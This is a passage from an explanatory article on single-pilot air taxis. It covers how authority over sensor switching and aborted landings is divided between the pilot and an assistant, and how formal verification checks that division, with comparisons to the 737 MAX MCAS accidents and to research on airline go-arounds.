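In the proof, "reliable" means only that a sensor has passed the agreement test, so the proof does not guarantee that the aircraft will use a good sensor whenever it has one. When lidar and the inertial unit are wrong together, a pilot who trusts the assistant and agrees will move the aircraft from a correct position to a wrong one, and both properties will still hold. A pilot who stubbornly disagrees will keep the correct position, but when GPS is wrong, the same pilot will keep the aircraft on a bad sensor, and the properties will still hold.

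The rule also has a short delay. The aircraft changes to the sensor that the assistant recommended one step earlier, so the pilot gets the sensor that was offered rather than a last-moment substitute. The aircraft would do this even if that sensor had failed the test in the meantime. The property allows this because the sensor became unreliable only at this step.

The value of asking the pilot depends on whether the pilot has information that the test lacks, which is often the case. A pilot who can see a river directly below, when the recommended position is a block away from it, has evidence that comparing the three sensors cannot supply. Ganeriwala and colleagues help the pilot by showing all three positions on a map and describing the difference between them in everyday terms, such as within a building, a block or across town. In cloud, or over a district where every block looks alike,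 a pilot may have little information beyond the assistant's warning.

### When the pilot does not answer

The 2021 model assumes that the pilot always answers a warning. Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can really place requirements on a human, and describe the pilot's response as an expectation. They deferred the case of a pilot who is too busy to respond. Davis's *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* lists a delayed pilot response among the faults that the NASA project went on to analyse.

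Ganeriwala and colleagues published an analysis of a pilot who does not respond at all. They added a third possible response to the model, a neutral one, meaning that the pilot has neither agreed nor disagreed. An analysis program then looked for a counterexample, which is a sequence of events that the model allows but that breaks one of its requirements. It found one only two steps long:

1. GPS is the active sensor and becomes unreliable. Lidar is reliable, and the assistant recommends it. The pilot does not answer. So far the requirement holds, because GPS has only just become unreliable.
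2. The pilot still has not answered. GPS is still active and still unreliable, and its error has moved up into a more serious range.

At the second step, none of the three permitted explanations applies. The pilot has not disagreed, and at the previous step GPS was already unreliable and a reliable sensor was available. The aircraft is using an unreliable sensor even though it has a reliable one and nobody has decided to use the unreliable one.

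The problem is the switching rule, which changes the sensor only if the pilot answers "agree" and so treats silence the same as "disagree". A pilot who has looked outside and rejected the warning gets the same result as one who was talking to air traffic control and never saw it.

A counterexample doesn't show how often pilots would fail to answer, but this one requires only one bad sensor and one unanswered message, not an unlikely chain of events.

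### A switch after five seconds

Ganeriwala and colleagues' remedy is to let the assistant switch to another sensor by itself if the pilot has not responded within five seconds and a reliable alternative is available.

That moves the assistant from acting only with the pilot's consent (level 5 on Sheridan's scale) to acting unless the pilot vetoes (level 6). A pilot who answers within five seconds has the same power as before, but if the pilot does not answer, the assistant now acts when previously it would not have.

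| What the pilot does | Result if GPS is wrong | Result if the other two are wrong together |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees | Changes to a good sensor | Changes to a bad sensor |
| Disagrees | Keeps a bad sensor | Keeps a good sensor |
| Stays silent, 2021 rule | Keeps a bad sensor | Keeps a good sensor |
| Stays silent, five-second switch | Changes to a good sensor | Changes to a bad sensor |

The five-second switch is better when only GPS has failed and worse when lidar and the inertial unit have failed together. Among tall buildings, a GPS error is probably much more common than a joint failure of the other two, so switching seems a sensible default there. This assumes that lidar and the inertial unit are reasonably independent, which a designer would have to show for the particular aircraft.

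At 60 knots the aircraft covers about 150 metres in five seconds, so a much longer wait could leave it well off course. But a busy pilot may need more than five seconds to look at the display and work out what has happened, and the assistant may have switched sensors while the pilot is still investigating the warning.

Ganeriwala and colleagues do not explain why they chose five seconds, and their experiments could not test whether it is long enough. They scripted the pilot's responses in the learning trials, and in some later simulations the assistant changed sensors with no pilot input. Those simulations show that the software can make the switch, but not whether a busy pilot would notice the warning, understand it and object in time.

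The same paper states that the pilot "retains ultimate authority over final decisions". This is true in the sense that the pilot can overrule the assistant by answering within five seconds, but the pilot does not make every decision, because the assistant chooses the sensor if the pilot does not answer in that time. The pilot remains responsible for the flight, including a change of sensor they may not have noticed. The pilot would have more authority if they could also reverse the change afterwards, but the paper does not describe a way to do so.

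It is also unclear which errors the switch covers. According to Ganeriwala and colleagues, the assistant acts if the error is "within a safety threshold". This most naturally means that the error is small enough to be safe, but it could also mean that the error is in the worst of their four ranges, which they call "Safety". The assistant must not warn the pilot in the normal range and must always warn in the Safety range. In the two ranges between them, it learns from the pilot's past answers when to warn.

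Under the first reading, the assistant corrects modest errors itself and leaves large ones to the pilot. Under the second, it steps in only when the error is large. The second reading fits the rest of the paper better, because Ganeriwala and colleagues also write that the assistant always alerts the pilot when an error "falls within the safety threshold", and that phrase can only refer to large errors.

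If the second reading is right, the remedy does not fully solve the problem. In the two-step counterexample, the GPS error is at level 1 and then level 2, so it never reaches the Safety range. The five-second switch would not apply, and the aircraft would keep using the bad sensor until the error grew.

### Repeated action on one faulty sensor

The Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner with two pilots, had software that acted on data from a faulty sensor without waiting for the pilots' consent. Two of these aircraft crashed within five months.

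The 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous version of the 737, and they sit higher and further forward. In some unusual situations, such as the approach to a stall, they made the control column feel lighter than the regulations allow. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It monitored the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If the angle was too high while a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

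The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side, but MCAS used only one per flight. According to the Indonesian investigators' final report, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the pilots' manuals contained no information about MCAS.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with its left sensor reading about 21 degrees higher than the right. An engineer had fitted the misaligned sensor the day before to replace a faulty one. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a 2019 report by the American accident investigation agency, describes how MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds after the pilots retracted the flaps. The pilots raised the nose again with the electric trim switches on their control wheels. Using those switches reset MCAS, which pushed the nose down again five seconds later because the sensor still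 read too high.

The pilots briefly extended the flaps, which kept MCAS off for almost two minutes. After they retracted the flaps, the software pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered each push but did not fully cancel the last few. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

On 10 March 2019, the left sensor's reading on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after takeoff, 59.2 degrees above the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down twice. Judging by the flight data, the crew then used the cutout switches, which disconnect the electric trim and so stop MCAS. But the aircraft was still badly out of trim, and they had to keep pulling on the control column to hold it level. About half a minute before the crash, the electric trim was apparently on again. The pilots made two short trim inputs, and five seconds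 later MCAS pushed the nose down once more. All 157 people on board died.

Investigators disagree about why the Ethiopian sensor failed. Ethiopia's final report attributes the failure to electrical faults dating from the aircraft's production, while the NTSB concluded that an impact, most likely with a bird, knocked off the sensor's vane. In either case, a single failed sensor triggered MCAS.

### How long the pilots needed

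A different Lion Air crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault on its previous flight, and landed safely. Following FAA guidance, Boeing had assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would respond within three seconds. In a sense this crew did, because they pulled back on the control column two to three seconds after MCAS first acted. But they were reacting to the force on the column, not to its cause. KNKT found that they used the cutout switches only after 3 minutes and 40 seconds and 12 activations of MCAS.

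The bad sensor also set off a false stall warning that shook the captain's control column, and it made the speed and altitude displays on the two sides disagree. In its simulator tests, Boeing moved the stabilizer as MCAS would, without these other symptoms, and measured how pilots coped. The NTSB criticised the safety assessment for ignoring how several simultaneous alerts might affect the pilots' response.

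The air taxi's five-second limit has the same weakness. Five seconds may be plenty if a sensor fault occurs alone on a quiet flight, but if the fault sets off several other alerts, the pilot may spend that time on one of those. The pilot is then most likely to stay silent in the situations where they most need to understand what the assistant is about to do.

The comparison is limited because MCAS moved a control surface, whereas the assistant only changes a source of information. However, an autopilot that receives a new position may well turn the aircraft. Unlike a silent pilot, the 737 MAX crews objected repeatedly, and the software kept overriding them.

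### Two sensors or three

The 737 MAX could have detected the fault, because its two sensors gave widely different readings. Boeing had intended every aircraft to display a message when that happened, but the message worked only if the airline had chosen an optional angle-of-attack indicator, which the Lion Air aircraft did not have.

According to the FAA's review of the redesigned aircraft (2020), MCAS does not use the sensor reading if the two sensors differ by more than 5.5 degrees. This comparison does not identify the faulty sensor, but the aircraft can fly safely without MCAS for the rest of the trip. An air taxi among buildings cannot fly safely without knowing its position, so it has to choose a sensor and continue. It therefore needs a third sensor to settle the disagreement, which creates the risk that the two sensors that agree are the wrong ones.

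The FAA also required, more broadly, that after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system, safe flight must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. The original air taxi rule doesn't meet that standard, because a GPS failure stays dangerous until the pilot answers. The five-second switch does better, at least for errors large enough to trigger it. But when lidar and the inertial unit are wrong together, the pilot must still veto the switch within five seconds to keep the good sensor in use.

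Boeing also changed MCAS so that it can act only once each time the angle of attack rises too high. Pilots no longer reset it by using the trim switches, and it cannot act again until the angle has returned to a low value.

Neither air taxi paper specifies how long a pilot's "disagree" should last. In the 2021 model, the rule uses only the pilot's latest answer and requires a new one for as long as the sensor fails the test. With a five-second switch added, a pilot who had already rejected the change might have to reject it again every few seconds, and one missed reply would allow the change. The assistant could instead treat the first "disagree" as final until the sensors agree again. It would still have to warn the pilot if the gap between their readings grew, in case the pilot had been wrong to object.

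## When a landing has to be aborted

In the second case from Bhattacharyya and colleagues, the air taxi is about to land, its GPS is still unreliable, and a damaged vehicle is on the landing pad. The pilot has to break off the landing and fly away, a maneuver called a go-around. An airliner usually goes around to try the same runway again, but the air taxi cannot use its pad while the vehicle is there, so the pilot also has to find another place to land before the battery runs low.

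### From the blocked pad to a new one

The pilot and the assistant go through five steps:

1. The pilot prepares to land, sees the vehicle and judges that the pad is unsafe.
2. The pilot calls for an aborted landing, which opens a rerouting checklist.
3. The assistant repeats its warning about GPS and gives the position it has worked out from the other sensors.
4. The assistant calculates routes to other landing sites and presents the best one, with detailed reasons.
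5. The pilot acknowledges the position, then either accepts the proposed site or asks for alternatives, reads the reasons for each and chooses one.

The assistant repeats the sensor warning when a landing is aborted because every new route starts from the aircraft's present position. A pilot who had forgotten the warning could otherwise follow a good route from the wrong place. But if lidar and the inertial unit are both wrong, the assistant repeats a wrong position when the pilot has even less time to check it.

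The assistant uses one program with a set of rules to handle the exchange with the pilot and a separate program to do the calculations. When a landing is aborted, the second program finds nearby airports and looks for routes over less populated areas, presumably to put fewer people at risk if the aircraft comes down. In a city it would need much more information, such as whether each pad is free and large enough, and how windy it is there. Bhattacharyya and colleagues do not list any of this among the program's calculations, nor do they list the energy left in the battery.

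### Calling a play

In the paper's terms, the pilot "calls plays" to tell the assistant the goal. The phrase comes from team sports, where someone calls the name of a rehearsed move and every player knows their part. The "Abort landing" play includes a position check, a list of sites and a set of routes, so the pilot does not have to ask for each one separately.

That suits a pilot who is busy flying, but it also fixes each play's contents in advance. The abort play goes straight to other landing sites. If someone were about to tow away the vehicle blocking the pad, the pilot might prefer to circle for two minutes and land there, but the published case has no play for that.

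*Comparison and synthesis of two aerospace case studies* (Tokadlı and Dorneich, 2023) describes a trial of a similar interface, called Playbook. Twenty pilots used it in a simulator to hand tasks to an automated co-pilot on an airliner with one human pilot. They were willing to hand over as many tasks as possible, and did not feel that their workload would be much higher than in a two-pilot crew. They found that they had become supervisors, and relied on Playbook to see what the automated co-pilot was doing and why. They wanted the automated co-pilot to take a fuller part in decisions, but said they would still rather work with a human.

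### Who notices first

In the aborted landing, the pilot notices the problem and the assistant helps with what follows, whereas in the sensor case the assistant notices the problem and the pilot judges whether the assistant is right. Bhattacharyya and colleagues chose the two cases to include both orders. The roles also fit what the pilot and the software can each detect. Software can compare three positions continuously, which a pilot flying between buildings cannot do. But in the model, the assistant cannot see the pad, so it has to rely on the pilot's report that something is in the way.

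This division of roles affects which mistakes the team can catch. The pilot can reject a false sensor warning from the assistant. If the pilot calls off a safe landing, the assistant starts looking for other sites. That seems right, because a pilot with doubts about a pad should not have to override the software to abort. Continuing with an unsafe landing is a more serious mistake. If the pilot is looking into a low sun and misses a vehicle on the pad, there is nobody else in the cockpit to notice it, whereas on an airliner the monitoring pilot might have spoken up.

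### When the abort option closes

The model includes a weight-on-wheels sensor, which detects when the landing gear is carrying the aircraft. From then on, the software treats the landing as complete, and an abort command no longer makes sense because the aircraft would have to take off again, which is a different procedure. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that the display could grey out the abort option outside the landing phase so that the pilot cannot choose it then.

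Airliners can abort later in the landing. According to *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), a report for the Flight Safety Foundation, a crew can still go around after touching down, until they deploy the thrust reversers. An air taxi could probably also lift off again just after touching the pad if the pilot saw a problem. The model's cutoff is therefore as much a procedural choice as a physical limit.

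The abort option also depends on the weight-on-wheels sensor. If that sensor failed and gave its signal while the aircraft was still hovering, the option would become unavailable. The pilot could presumably still climb, but without the checklist or the new routes. Checking the signal against the aircraft's height would be a sensible precaution.

### What a minute of hovering costs

Nothing in the case limits how long the pilot may spend asking for alternatives and reading the reasons. A real battery would.

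The following numbers are invented to show the effect. An air taxi breaks off its landing with 40 kWh in the battery. It needs 8 kWh to climb away and 10 kWh for the next landing, and the pilot wants to keep 12 kWh in reserve. In cruise it uses 1 kWh per kilometre. The distance it can cover is therefore

(40 − 8 − 10 − 12) kWh ÷ 1 kWh per km = 10 km.

Now suppose the pilot hovers near the blocked pad while deciding. If hovering takes 400 kW, one minute uses about 6.7 kWh and leaves a reach of about 3.3 km. Every nine seconds of hovering costs another kilometre. With pads 3, 6 and 9 km away, the choices soon run out:

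| Time spent hovering | Energy used | Reach left | Pads still in reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 kWh | 10 km | 3, 6 and 9 km |
| 30 seconds | 3.3 kWh | 6.7 km | 3 and 6 km |
| 60 seconds | 6.7 kWh | 3.3 km | 3 km |
| 90 seconds | 10 kWh | 0 km | None |

A pilot who hovers for 20 seconds while reading the assistant's reasons loses 2.2 km of range, which may be enough to put the recommended pad out of reach. A detour can have the same effect. Suppose the direct route to the 6 km pad crosses a crowded district, and the way around it is 8 km. The aircraft can take the longer route if it leaves at once, but not after 30 seconds of hovering. An assistant that ranked routes only by the number of people below would still recommend the detour when the aircraft could no longer complete it.

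At 180 km/h, the same aircraft uses 3 kWh a minute, less than half of what it uses in the hover, so choosing a pad in forward flight saves energy. Little of the energy used is wasted if the aircraft is already flying toward a likely pad. A better procedure might be to climb away first, toward the area with the most usable pads, and choose the destination on the way. The assistant could also show how much longer each pad will stay within reach.

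Feary, Kaneshige and colleagues, in *An Examination of Powered-Lift Aircraft Operations in Urban Areas*, built time pressure into a NASA simulator study of eVTOL approaches. They told pilots to land as quickly as possible, because they expected heat and battery capacity to limit hover time, and they displayed the battery's charge. The aircraft also stays fast until late in the approach, then slows from 70 knots by 2.5 knots every second, stopping in 28 seconds and about half a kilometre. This saves energy, reduces noise and keeps more options open for a diversion, but the deceleration is harder than helicopters normally use, and the pilot gets a slow, close look at the pad only in the last half-minute.

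### Reserves in minutes and in energy

Under American visual flight rules, an airplane must have enough fuel or energy to reach its first intended landing place and then cruise for another 30 minutes by day or 45 at night. A helicopter needs a reserve of only 20 minutes. The FAA's 2024 rule for powered lift lets these aircraft use the helicopter figure if they can land vertically anywhere along the route. Otherwise the airplane figures apply. Visual flights do not need a planned alternate landing site, but instrument flights generally do unless the forecast for the destination is good enough.

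In 2024, the European Union adopted rules for piloted air taxis that depend more on the particular aircraft and route. The operator has to calculate the energy needed for the trip, contingencies and a final reserve, and plan landing sites that the aircraft can still reach after a critical failure.

In the invented example, 20 minutes of cruise at 180 km/h would take 60 kWh. An aircraft that had used exactly what its pilot planned would arrive over the blocked pad with 60 kWh, so the one with 40 kWh has already used a third of its reserve. The 12 kWh that its pilot wants to keep would last only four minutes in cruise. The American rule governs planning, so pilots may use the reserve in flight when something unexpected happens.

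Counting in cruise minutes also overstates the reserve for an aircraft that lands vertically, because the same 60 kWh would last nine minutes in the hover. A rule based on the energy needed to go around, reach another pad and land there would fit these aircraft better, but regulators would have to trust the manufacturer's figures for each stage, including for an old battery on a cold day.

### Why airline crews rarely go around

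A vehicle on the pad is an obvious reason to go around, but airline crews more often face a less obvious one, an unstable approach. An approach is unstable if, below a set height, usually 1,000 or 500 feet, the aircraft is still too fast, too high, off to one side, descending too quickly or not fully set up for landing. Most airlines require a go-around if even one of these conditions applies.

Crews mostly ignore the rule that an unstable approach requires a go-around. Blajev and Curtis report that 3.5 to 4% of approaches are unstable and that only about 3% of those end in a go-around. Some of the data date from 2011 or earlier, but Campbell, Zaal and colleagues still used the 3% figure in *Go-Around Criteria Refinement for Transport Category Aircraft*, later research for the FAA and NASA.

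Most airlines that track how often their pilots abort a landing when the rule requires it privately gave Blajev and Curtis similarly low figures, but a couple reported rates close to 100%. If those high figures are right, the low rate elsewhere has more to do with how airlines manage the rule than with pilots' fixed habits.

The Foundation sponsored a survey of 2,340 airline pilots to find out why they continue unstable approaches. Each pilot described one unstable approach from the past five years that had ended in either a landing or a go-around. If a pilot had experienced both, the researchers chose at random which one to describe. The two groups differed most in how dangerous the approach had seemed. On a six-point scale, pilots describing a go-around rated the risk from the instability at 4.2, while those describing a landing rated it at 2.4.

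*Why Do We Forgo the Go-Around?* (Smith, Jamieson and Curtis, 2013) suggests that pilots continue unstable approaches partly because, in good weather, they can see the runway from miles away and assume they can fix the problem before they reach it. Pilots who had carried on also reported less discussion in the cockpit, more discomfort about challenging a colleague and less expectation that the company would support a go-around than those who went around. They thought the official limits were unrealistic. Since nearly everyone continues unstable approaches to landing and nearly all of those landings go well, breaking the rule comes to seem normal. Many pilots still regretted carrying on afterwards.

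Managers often did not know how frequently crews obeyed the rule. Blajev and Curtis report that 54 managers gave a figure for their own airline based on its flight data. Forty of them put it at 10% or more, which was probably too high.

The survey relied on memory, and pilots who remember going around may remember feeling more alarmed than they did at the time. Random assignment accounts for differences between pilots but doesn't correct for this hindsight bias.

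In the same study, 56% of pilots who described a go-around remembered someone prompting the crew to do it, compared with 13% of those who had landed. The prompts may not have caused all of that difference, because a worse approach gives a colleague more reason to speak up. But a pilot flying an air taxi alone may get no prompt unless the assistant gives one.

### Prompt, recommend or command

If an approach is going wrong, the assistant could state a fact, such as "20 knots fast", recommend a go-around and name the next pad, or give a command, "go around", which the pilot has to obey at once. The pilot flies the go-around in all three cases. Software that flew it without the pilot's consent would raise the same questions of authority as an automatic emergency landing.

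Blajev and Curtis propose that airline crews escalate from prompts to a command. In their example, the monitoring pilot calls "unstable" at 500 feet and repeats it every 100 feet until the pilot flying fixes the problem. If the approach is still unstable at a set point, the call changes to "go-around". They also want airlines to install automated systems that monitor the approach, and think these may do more than anything else to improve decisions about going around. An automated call is a plain statement of fact and does not depend on a junior pilot's willingness to contradict a captain. They base this view mainly on the survey and on experience with terrain warnings.

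Another recommendation is that crews make certain calls on every approach. If a monitoring pilot speaks only when something is wrong, silence may mean that all is well or that the pilot has missed the problem. Requiring the call every time removes this ambiguity, because a missing call shows that something is wrong. An air taxi's assistant could likewise announce "speed and path stable" at a fixed height on every approach. The wording would need care, because a pilot who heard only "stable" might think the pad was clear, which the assistant in this case cannot know.

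With a camera that could recognise obstacles, the assistant could also alert the pilot to anything on the pad. If there are ten seconds or more before touchdown, "Vehicle on pad" would probably be enough, since the pilot can look and confirm it. A command to abort makes more sense in the last few seconds or in poor visibility, if the camera system is rarely wrong. Even then, pilots may not obey it, as experience with collision alerts shows.

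Advice to go around should account for where the aircraft can go next. In the invented example, an air taxi with 20 kWh left would need 18 kWh to climb away and land again. It could travel at most 2 km, with no reserve. If there were no pad within that distance, setting down on a clear corner of the blocked pad might be safer than going around, and a standard command to go around would be bad advice.

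### The risk of an unnecessary go-around

A go-around has risks of its own. According to Blajev and Curtis, one in ten of the go-arounds that crews report has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits. The aircraft is low, the pilots suddenly add power and change its configuration, and controllers may give complicated new instructions. Most pilots rarely perform go-arounds, so they get little practice outside training.

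The project also reviewed 64 accidents and incidents from 2000 to 2012 that involved a go-around. The go-around created a high risk in 18 of them, a moderate risk in 25 and none in 21. The main dangers were losing control, flying into the ground and colliding with another aircraft. The reviewers did not pick these events at random, so the proportions do not apply to go-arounds in general.

If crews went around from all 400 unstable approaches in 10,000, they would fly 388 more go-arounds than now. Applying the one-in-ten figure gives a rough estimate that about 39 of those might have a potentially hazardous outcome. Many of these outcomes would be minor, and some of the landings avoided would have been worse. The estimate still helps explain why Blajev and Curtis want airlines to relax limits that catch very low-risk approaches, as well as enforce the rule better.

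For an air taxi, an unnecessary go-around also uses energy and may send the aircraft to a pad where it is not expected. A second one soon afterwards could leave the pilot with nowhere to land. An assistant that often recommended go-arounds for small deviations could therefore make flights less safe, even if each recommendation followed the rules.

### How late a pilot can decide

Campbell and colleagues tested how low an airliner can be before it is too late to correct an unstable approach. In two simulator experiments, airline pilots had to land from approaches that started at 500 or 300 feet, or in one experiment 100 feet, with the aircraft off course, too high or too fast. They were not allowed to go around. Their landings from 300 feet were about as good as those from 500 feet, but their landings from 100 feet were clearly worse, because the pilots had too little time to correct the errors.

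The researchers therefore proposed a simpler rule. Crews would check the approach at 1,000 and 500 feet and could continue if they were correcting any problem. If the aircraft was still outside the limits at 300 feet, they would have to go around.

In a third experiment, 24 pilots tried a version of this rule and were free to go around. They did so in 416 of 768 approaches, or 54%. Comparing this with the 3% in real flights means little, because the simulated flights had no passengers or schedule, many approaches had deliberate faults, and the pilots knew the study was about unstable approaches.

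Fourteen pilots found the new rule acceptable and ten did not, and they split evenly on whether to change the 300-foot limit. Across the experiments, individual pilots' average risk ratings ranged from 1.3 to 15 out of 20. Any fixed limit in an assistant will therefore seem too strict to some pilots and too loose to others. Landing quality is a better guide for setting the limit, because it depended much less on who was flying.

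The 300-foot figure will not apply to an air taxi, which slows to a hover before it touches down, but researchers could use the same method. They could start eVTOL approaches with known errors at different distances from the pad, have pilots complete the landing, and see at what point the pilots can no longer correct the errors.

### Help after the go-around

In the experiment closest to the blocked-pad case, Minaskan, Alban-Dromoy and colleagues had pilots fly an Airbus A320 simulator alone toward Bremen with about 50 minutes of fuel (*Human intelligent machine teaming in single pilot operation*). A controller told them to go around because a truck was stuck on the runway. The wind then changed, part of the electrical system failed, and they had to land on a different runway before the fuel ran out.

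Some pilots had no assistant, while others had one that answered only when asked, one that offered information unprompted, or one that also explained its reasons. A hidden person played the assistant, speaking to the pilot and sending messages to an augmented-reality headset. This let the researchers test the idea before the software existed, but a software assistant might misunderstand more and answer more slowly.

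Pilots with the explaining assistant reported the best awareness of the situation, scoring 22 on a standard questionnaire, compared with 15.1 for pilots in normal two-person crews. Neither this difference nor the differences in workload were statistically significant, though Minaskan and colleagues take the scores as support for an assistant that volunteers information and explains it. Each group had only five to seven pilots. Those with the explaining assistant were also 48 years old on average, compared with 28 for those with no assistant, so age or experience could account for some of the gap.

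The experiment tested what happens after the controller orders a go-around, when the pilot has to find another runway with little fuel. Because the controller had already made the decision, it did not test whether an assistant helps a pilot decide to break off a landing. In interviews beforehand, pilots said they wanted enough information to make the decision themselves in the time available, rather than hand everything over to a system. The rerouting checklist is meant to provide roughly that information.

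The NASA study by Feary and colleagues tested a different kind of help for eVTOL pilots, an automated hover mode. Eleven pilots, most of them employed by regulators, were due to fly 45 approaches each. They tried three versions of the mode. The simplest version only held the hover, while the most automated also slowed the aircraft to stop at a point the pilot had picked.

On some approaches, another aircraft got in the way, in one scenario by taxiing to the landing pad, and the pilot had to manoeuvre to avoid it. Pilots said they could see the conflicting traffic but had trouble judging their distance from airborne aircraft. The researchers had not finished analysing the flight data when they published, so they could not yet say whether the extra automation helped pilots deal with these conflicts. Most pilots thought the controls and displays could be good enough for flight tests, but not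 yet for ordinary pilots on real flights.

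## Checking the division of authority before flight

Engineers can use proof to settle whether an assistant could ever change the position sensor after the pilot has said no, if they describe the design exactly enough for a computer to reason about it. The proof covers every sequence of sensor readings and replies that the description allows. Simulator trials cannot rule out such a change because they show only how particular pilots handled particular flights, and nobody could fly every possible sequence.

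### A contract for each member of the team

Bhattacharyya and colleagues used assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each part of the system has a contract stating what it assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. A computer checks whether the contracts together imply a property of the whole team. The check does not examine how each part works internally, which keeps the problem small enough to solve.

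A simplified version of the sensor case needs two contracts. Time runs in steps.

- **Pilot:** answers "agree" or "disagree" one step after a warning that the active sensor is unreliable, and at no other time.
- **Assistant:** recommends a reliable replacement whenever there is one. If the pilot agrees, it changes to the sensor it recommended one step earlier. Otherwise it keeps the active sensor.

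Let *A*(*t*) be the active sensor at step *t*, and *P*(*t*) the pilot's answer at that step. The rule that the sensor does not change if the pilot disagrees is then

*P*(*t*) = disagree ⇒ *A*(*t*) = *A*(*t* − 1),

where the arrow means "implies". The proof is short. The assistant may change the sensor only when *P*(*t*) = agree, and the pilot cannot give both answers at once, so after "disagree" the sensor stays the same.

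This proof does not use the pilot's contract, so the rule would hold even for a pilot who answered at random. The contract is needed for another property, that the aircraft uses an unreliable sensor only if the pilot disagreed, the sensor has only just failed, or no reliable replacement was available. Suppose GPS fails at step 1 and the assistant recommends lidar. The contract requires the pilot to answer at step 2. If the pilot agrees, lidar becomes active, and if the pilot disagrees, the property allows the aircraft to keep using GPS. Without the contract, the pilot could stay silent and the property would fail, as Ganeriwala and colleagues found when they modelled a silent pilot.

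A person can check two contracts by hand, but a real design has many more. Bhattacharyya and colleagues described their design in AADL, a standard language for modelling embedded computer systems. An add-on called AGREE then searched for a sequence of events that satisfies every contract but breaks the property. If no such sequence exists, the property is proved.

Contracts can also contradict themselves. No software could satisfy a contract that required the assistant to both change and keep the sensor in the same situation. A checker could then "prove" anything about the team, because no behaviour would satisfy the contracts. Engineers can look for such conflicts with a separate test called realizability analysis.

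### What a requirement on a pilot means

Software that breaks a requirement has a defect, but a requirement on a pilot is an assumption about what the pilot will do. Bhattacharyya and colleagues put the word "requirement" in quotation marks for this reason. They suggest using the display to enforce part of the assumption, as with the greyed-out abort option, and having engineers test the rest with people in a simulator.

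The most important assumption in the sensor case is that the pilot answers the warning. Only evidence from real pilots can support this, because a display can prevent a wrong command by greying out a button but cannot make a pilot respond. In the model, the answer also comes one step after the warning, but Bhattacharyya and colleagues do not say how many seconds a step lasts.

Ganeriwala and colleagues proved nine team properties, one of which is that the operator responds to the assistant's alerts about unreliable sensors. This property only repeats the pilot's contract, so it is not a finding about how pilots behave. When they allowed the pilot to stay silent, the property failed "trivially".

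### From a scenario to a checked agent

In the first of four phases, the team wrote the two scenarios with help from an expert on human-autonomy teaming and derived the requirements from these scenarios. In the second, they built the AADL model, which contains the pilot, the assistant, the three position sensors and the weight-on-wheels sensor, and proved the nine properties with AGREE.

In the third phase, the team built the working assistant, which they call an agent. They wrote it in Soar, a system for building software that reasons with if-then rules. One rule proposes the takeoff action if the aircraft is in its takeoff state and in vertical flight mode, and the throttle is below 0.9. The team chose Soar partly because its rules are close to formal logic, which makes them easier to verify.

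In the last phase, the team flew the agent in the X-Plane simulator and wrote a program to translate its rules for nuXmv, a model checker. A model checker explores the behaviour that a model allows and looks for counterexamples. The program turns the takeoff rule into a statement that the next action is "takeoff" if the three conditions hold, and otherwise stays unchanged.

The X-Plane simulator models the aircraft in detail but flies one sequence at a time. The model checker covers far more sequences but has no built-in description of how an aircraft behaves. Without one, it produced a counterexample in which the throttle was fully open and the altitude stayed at zero. In another, the sensors went wrong and recovered before the agent had diagnosed the fault.

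The team added a template of the aircraft's behaviour, based on X-Plane, to give the checker realistic inputs. Using the template is clearly right for the throttle. The second counterexample is more realistic, because GPS might well recover as soon as an aircraft clears a tall building. A template that excluded such brief faults would make the proof easier by omitting something that happens in cities.

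Bhattacharyya and colleagues used a model checker to run 24 queries about the agent's behaviour in the sensor case and 26 in the aborted landing. They checked, for example, whether the throttle could ever exceed its maximum and whether a large GPS error always leads the agent to mark the sensor as unreliable. The sensor queries took between 6 and 67 steps to run, and the landing queries between 44 and 140. These counts do not measure how much of the agent's behaviour the queries covered.

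### The errors they found

The team lists nine errors. Five were in the agent's design, two in the translation, one in the assistant's requirements and one in the pilot's.

The most serious problem for the pilot's authority was that the agent ignored whether the pilot agreed about the sensor. Another program, which ran the calculations and the link to the simulator, handled the reply instead. The agent also ignored the pilot's choice of landing site after an aborted landing. In either case, the pilot could have pressed the right button without affecting the agent's decisions.

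The pilot's requirements were wrong because they had the pilot choose a landing site one step after the options were ready, which was too late in the model. Engineers can correct this by rewriting the pilot's contract, but that does not make a real pilot choose any faster.

Model checking also found a smaller mistake that a test flight could easily miss. The agent had throttle rules for values below 0.9 and above 0.9 but none for exactly 0.9, so the throttle could go past its maximum of 1.0.

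A translation error also caused the checker to pass properties that should have failed. Soar does not require programmers to declare a variable's type, such as whole number or decimal, so the translator has to infer it, and it inferred the wrong type for the air brake. The team became suspicious because the checker proved some properties immediately. Engineers can guard against such errors by also checking properties that should fail.

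### An agent that did not match its contract

The architecture requires the agent to check that a replacement sensor is reliable before recommending a switch, but the agent does not do this. If GPS and lidar have both failed, the agent could propose lidar, and a pilot who agreed would switch from one failed sensor to another.

Because of this, the proof about unreliable sensors is still correct but does not apply to the software as built. The proof depends on "agree" leading to a good sensor. AGREE proved that a team has the property if its members satisfy their contracts, and this agent does not satisfy its own.

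Bhattacharyya and colleagues explain that they designed the agent and the architecture in parallel, and the two ended up with different interfaces. For example, the architecture distinguishes the active sensor from the recommended one, while the agent does not represent a recommended sensor. The two tools also express time differently. An AGREE property can easily refer to the previous step, but this is awkward in nuXmv, so the team had to check the nearest equivalent of each requirement.

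For the switching rule, they proved that the agent does not change the sensor until a sensor is faulty and the pilot agrees. They say this matches the intent of the original requirement but not its exact meaning. The proved property does not require the new sensor to be reliable.

They propose building the agent from the architecture's interface and requirements, and updating both together. The program that does the calculations would also need checking, because the translator handles only Soar rules.

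### Dangers missing from the model

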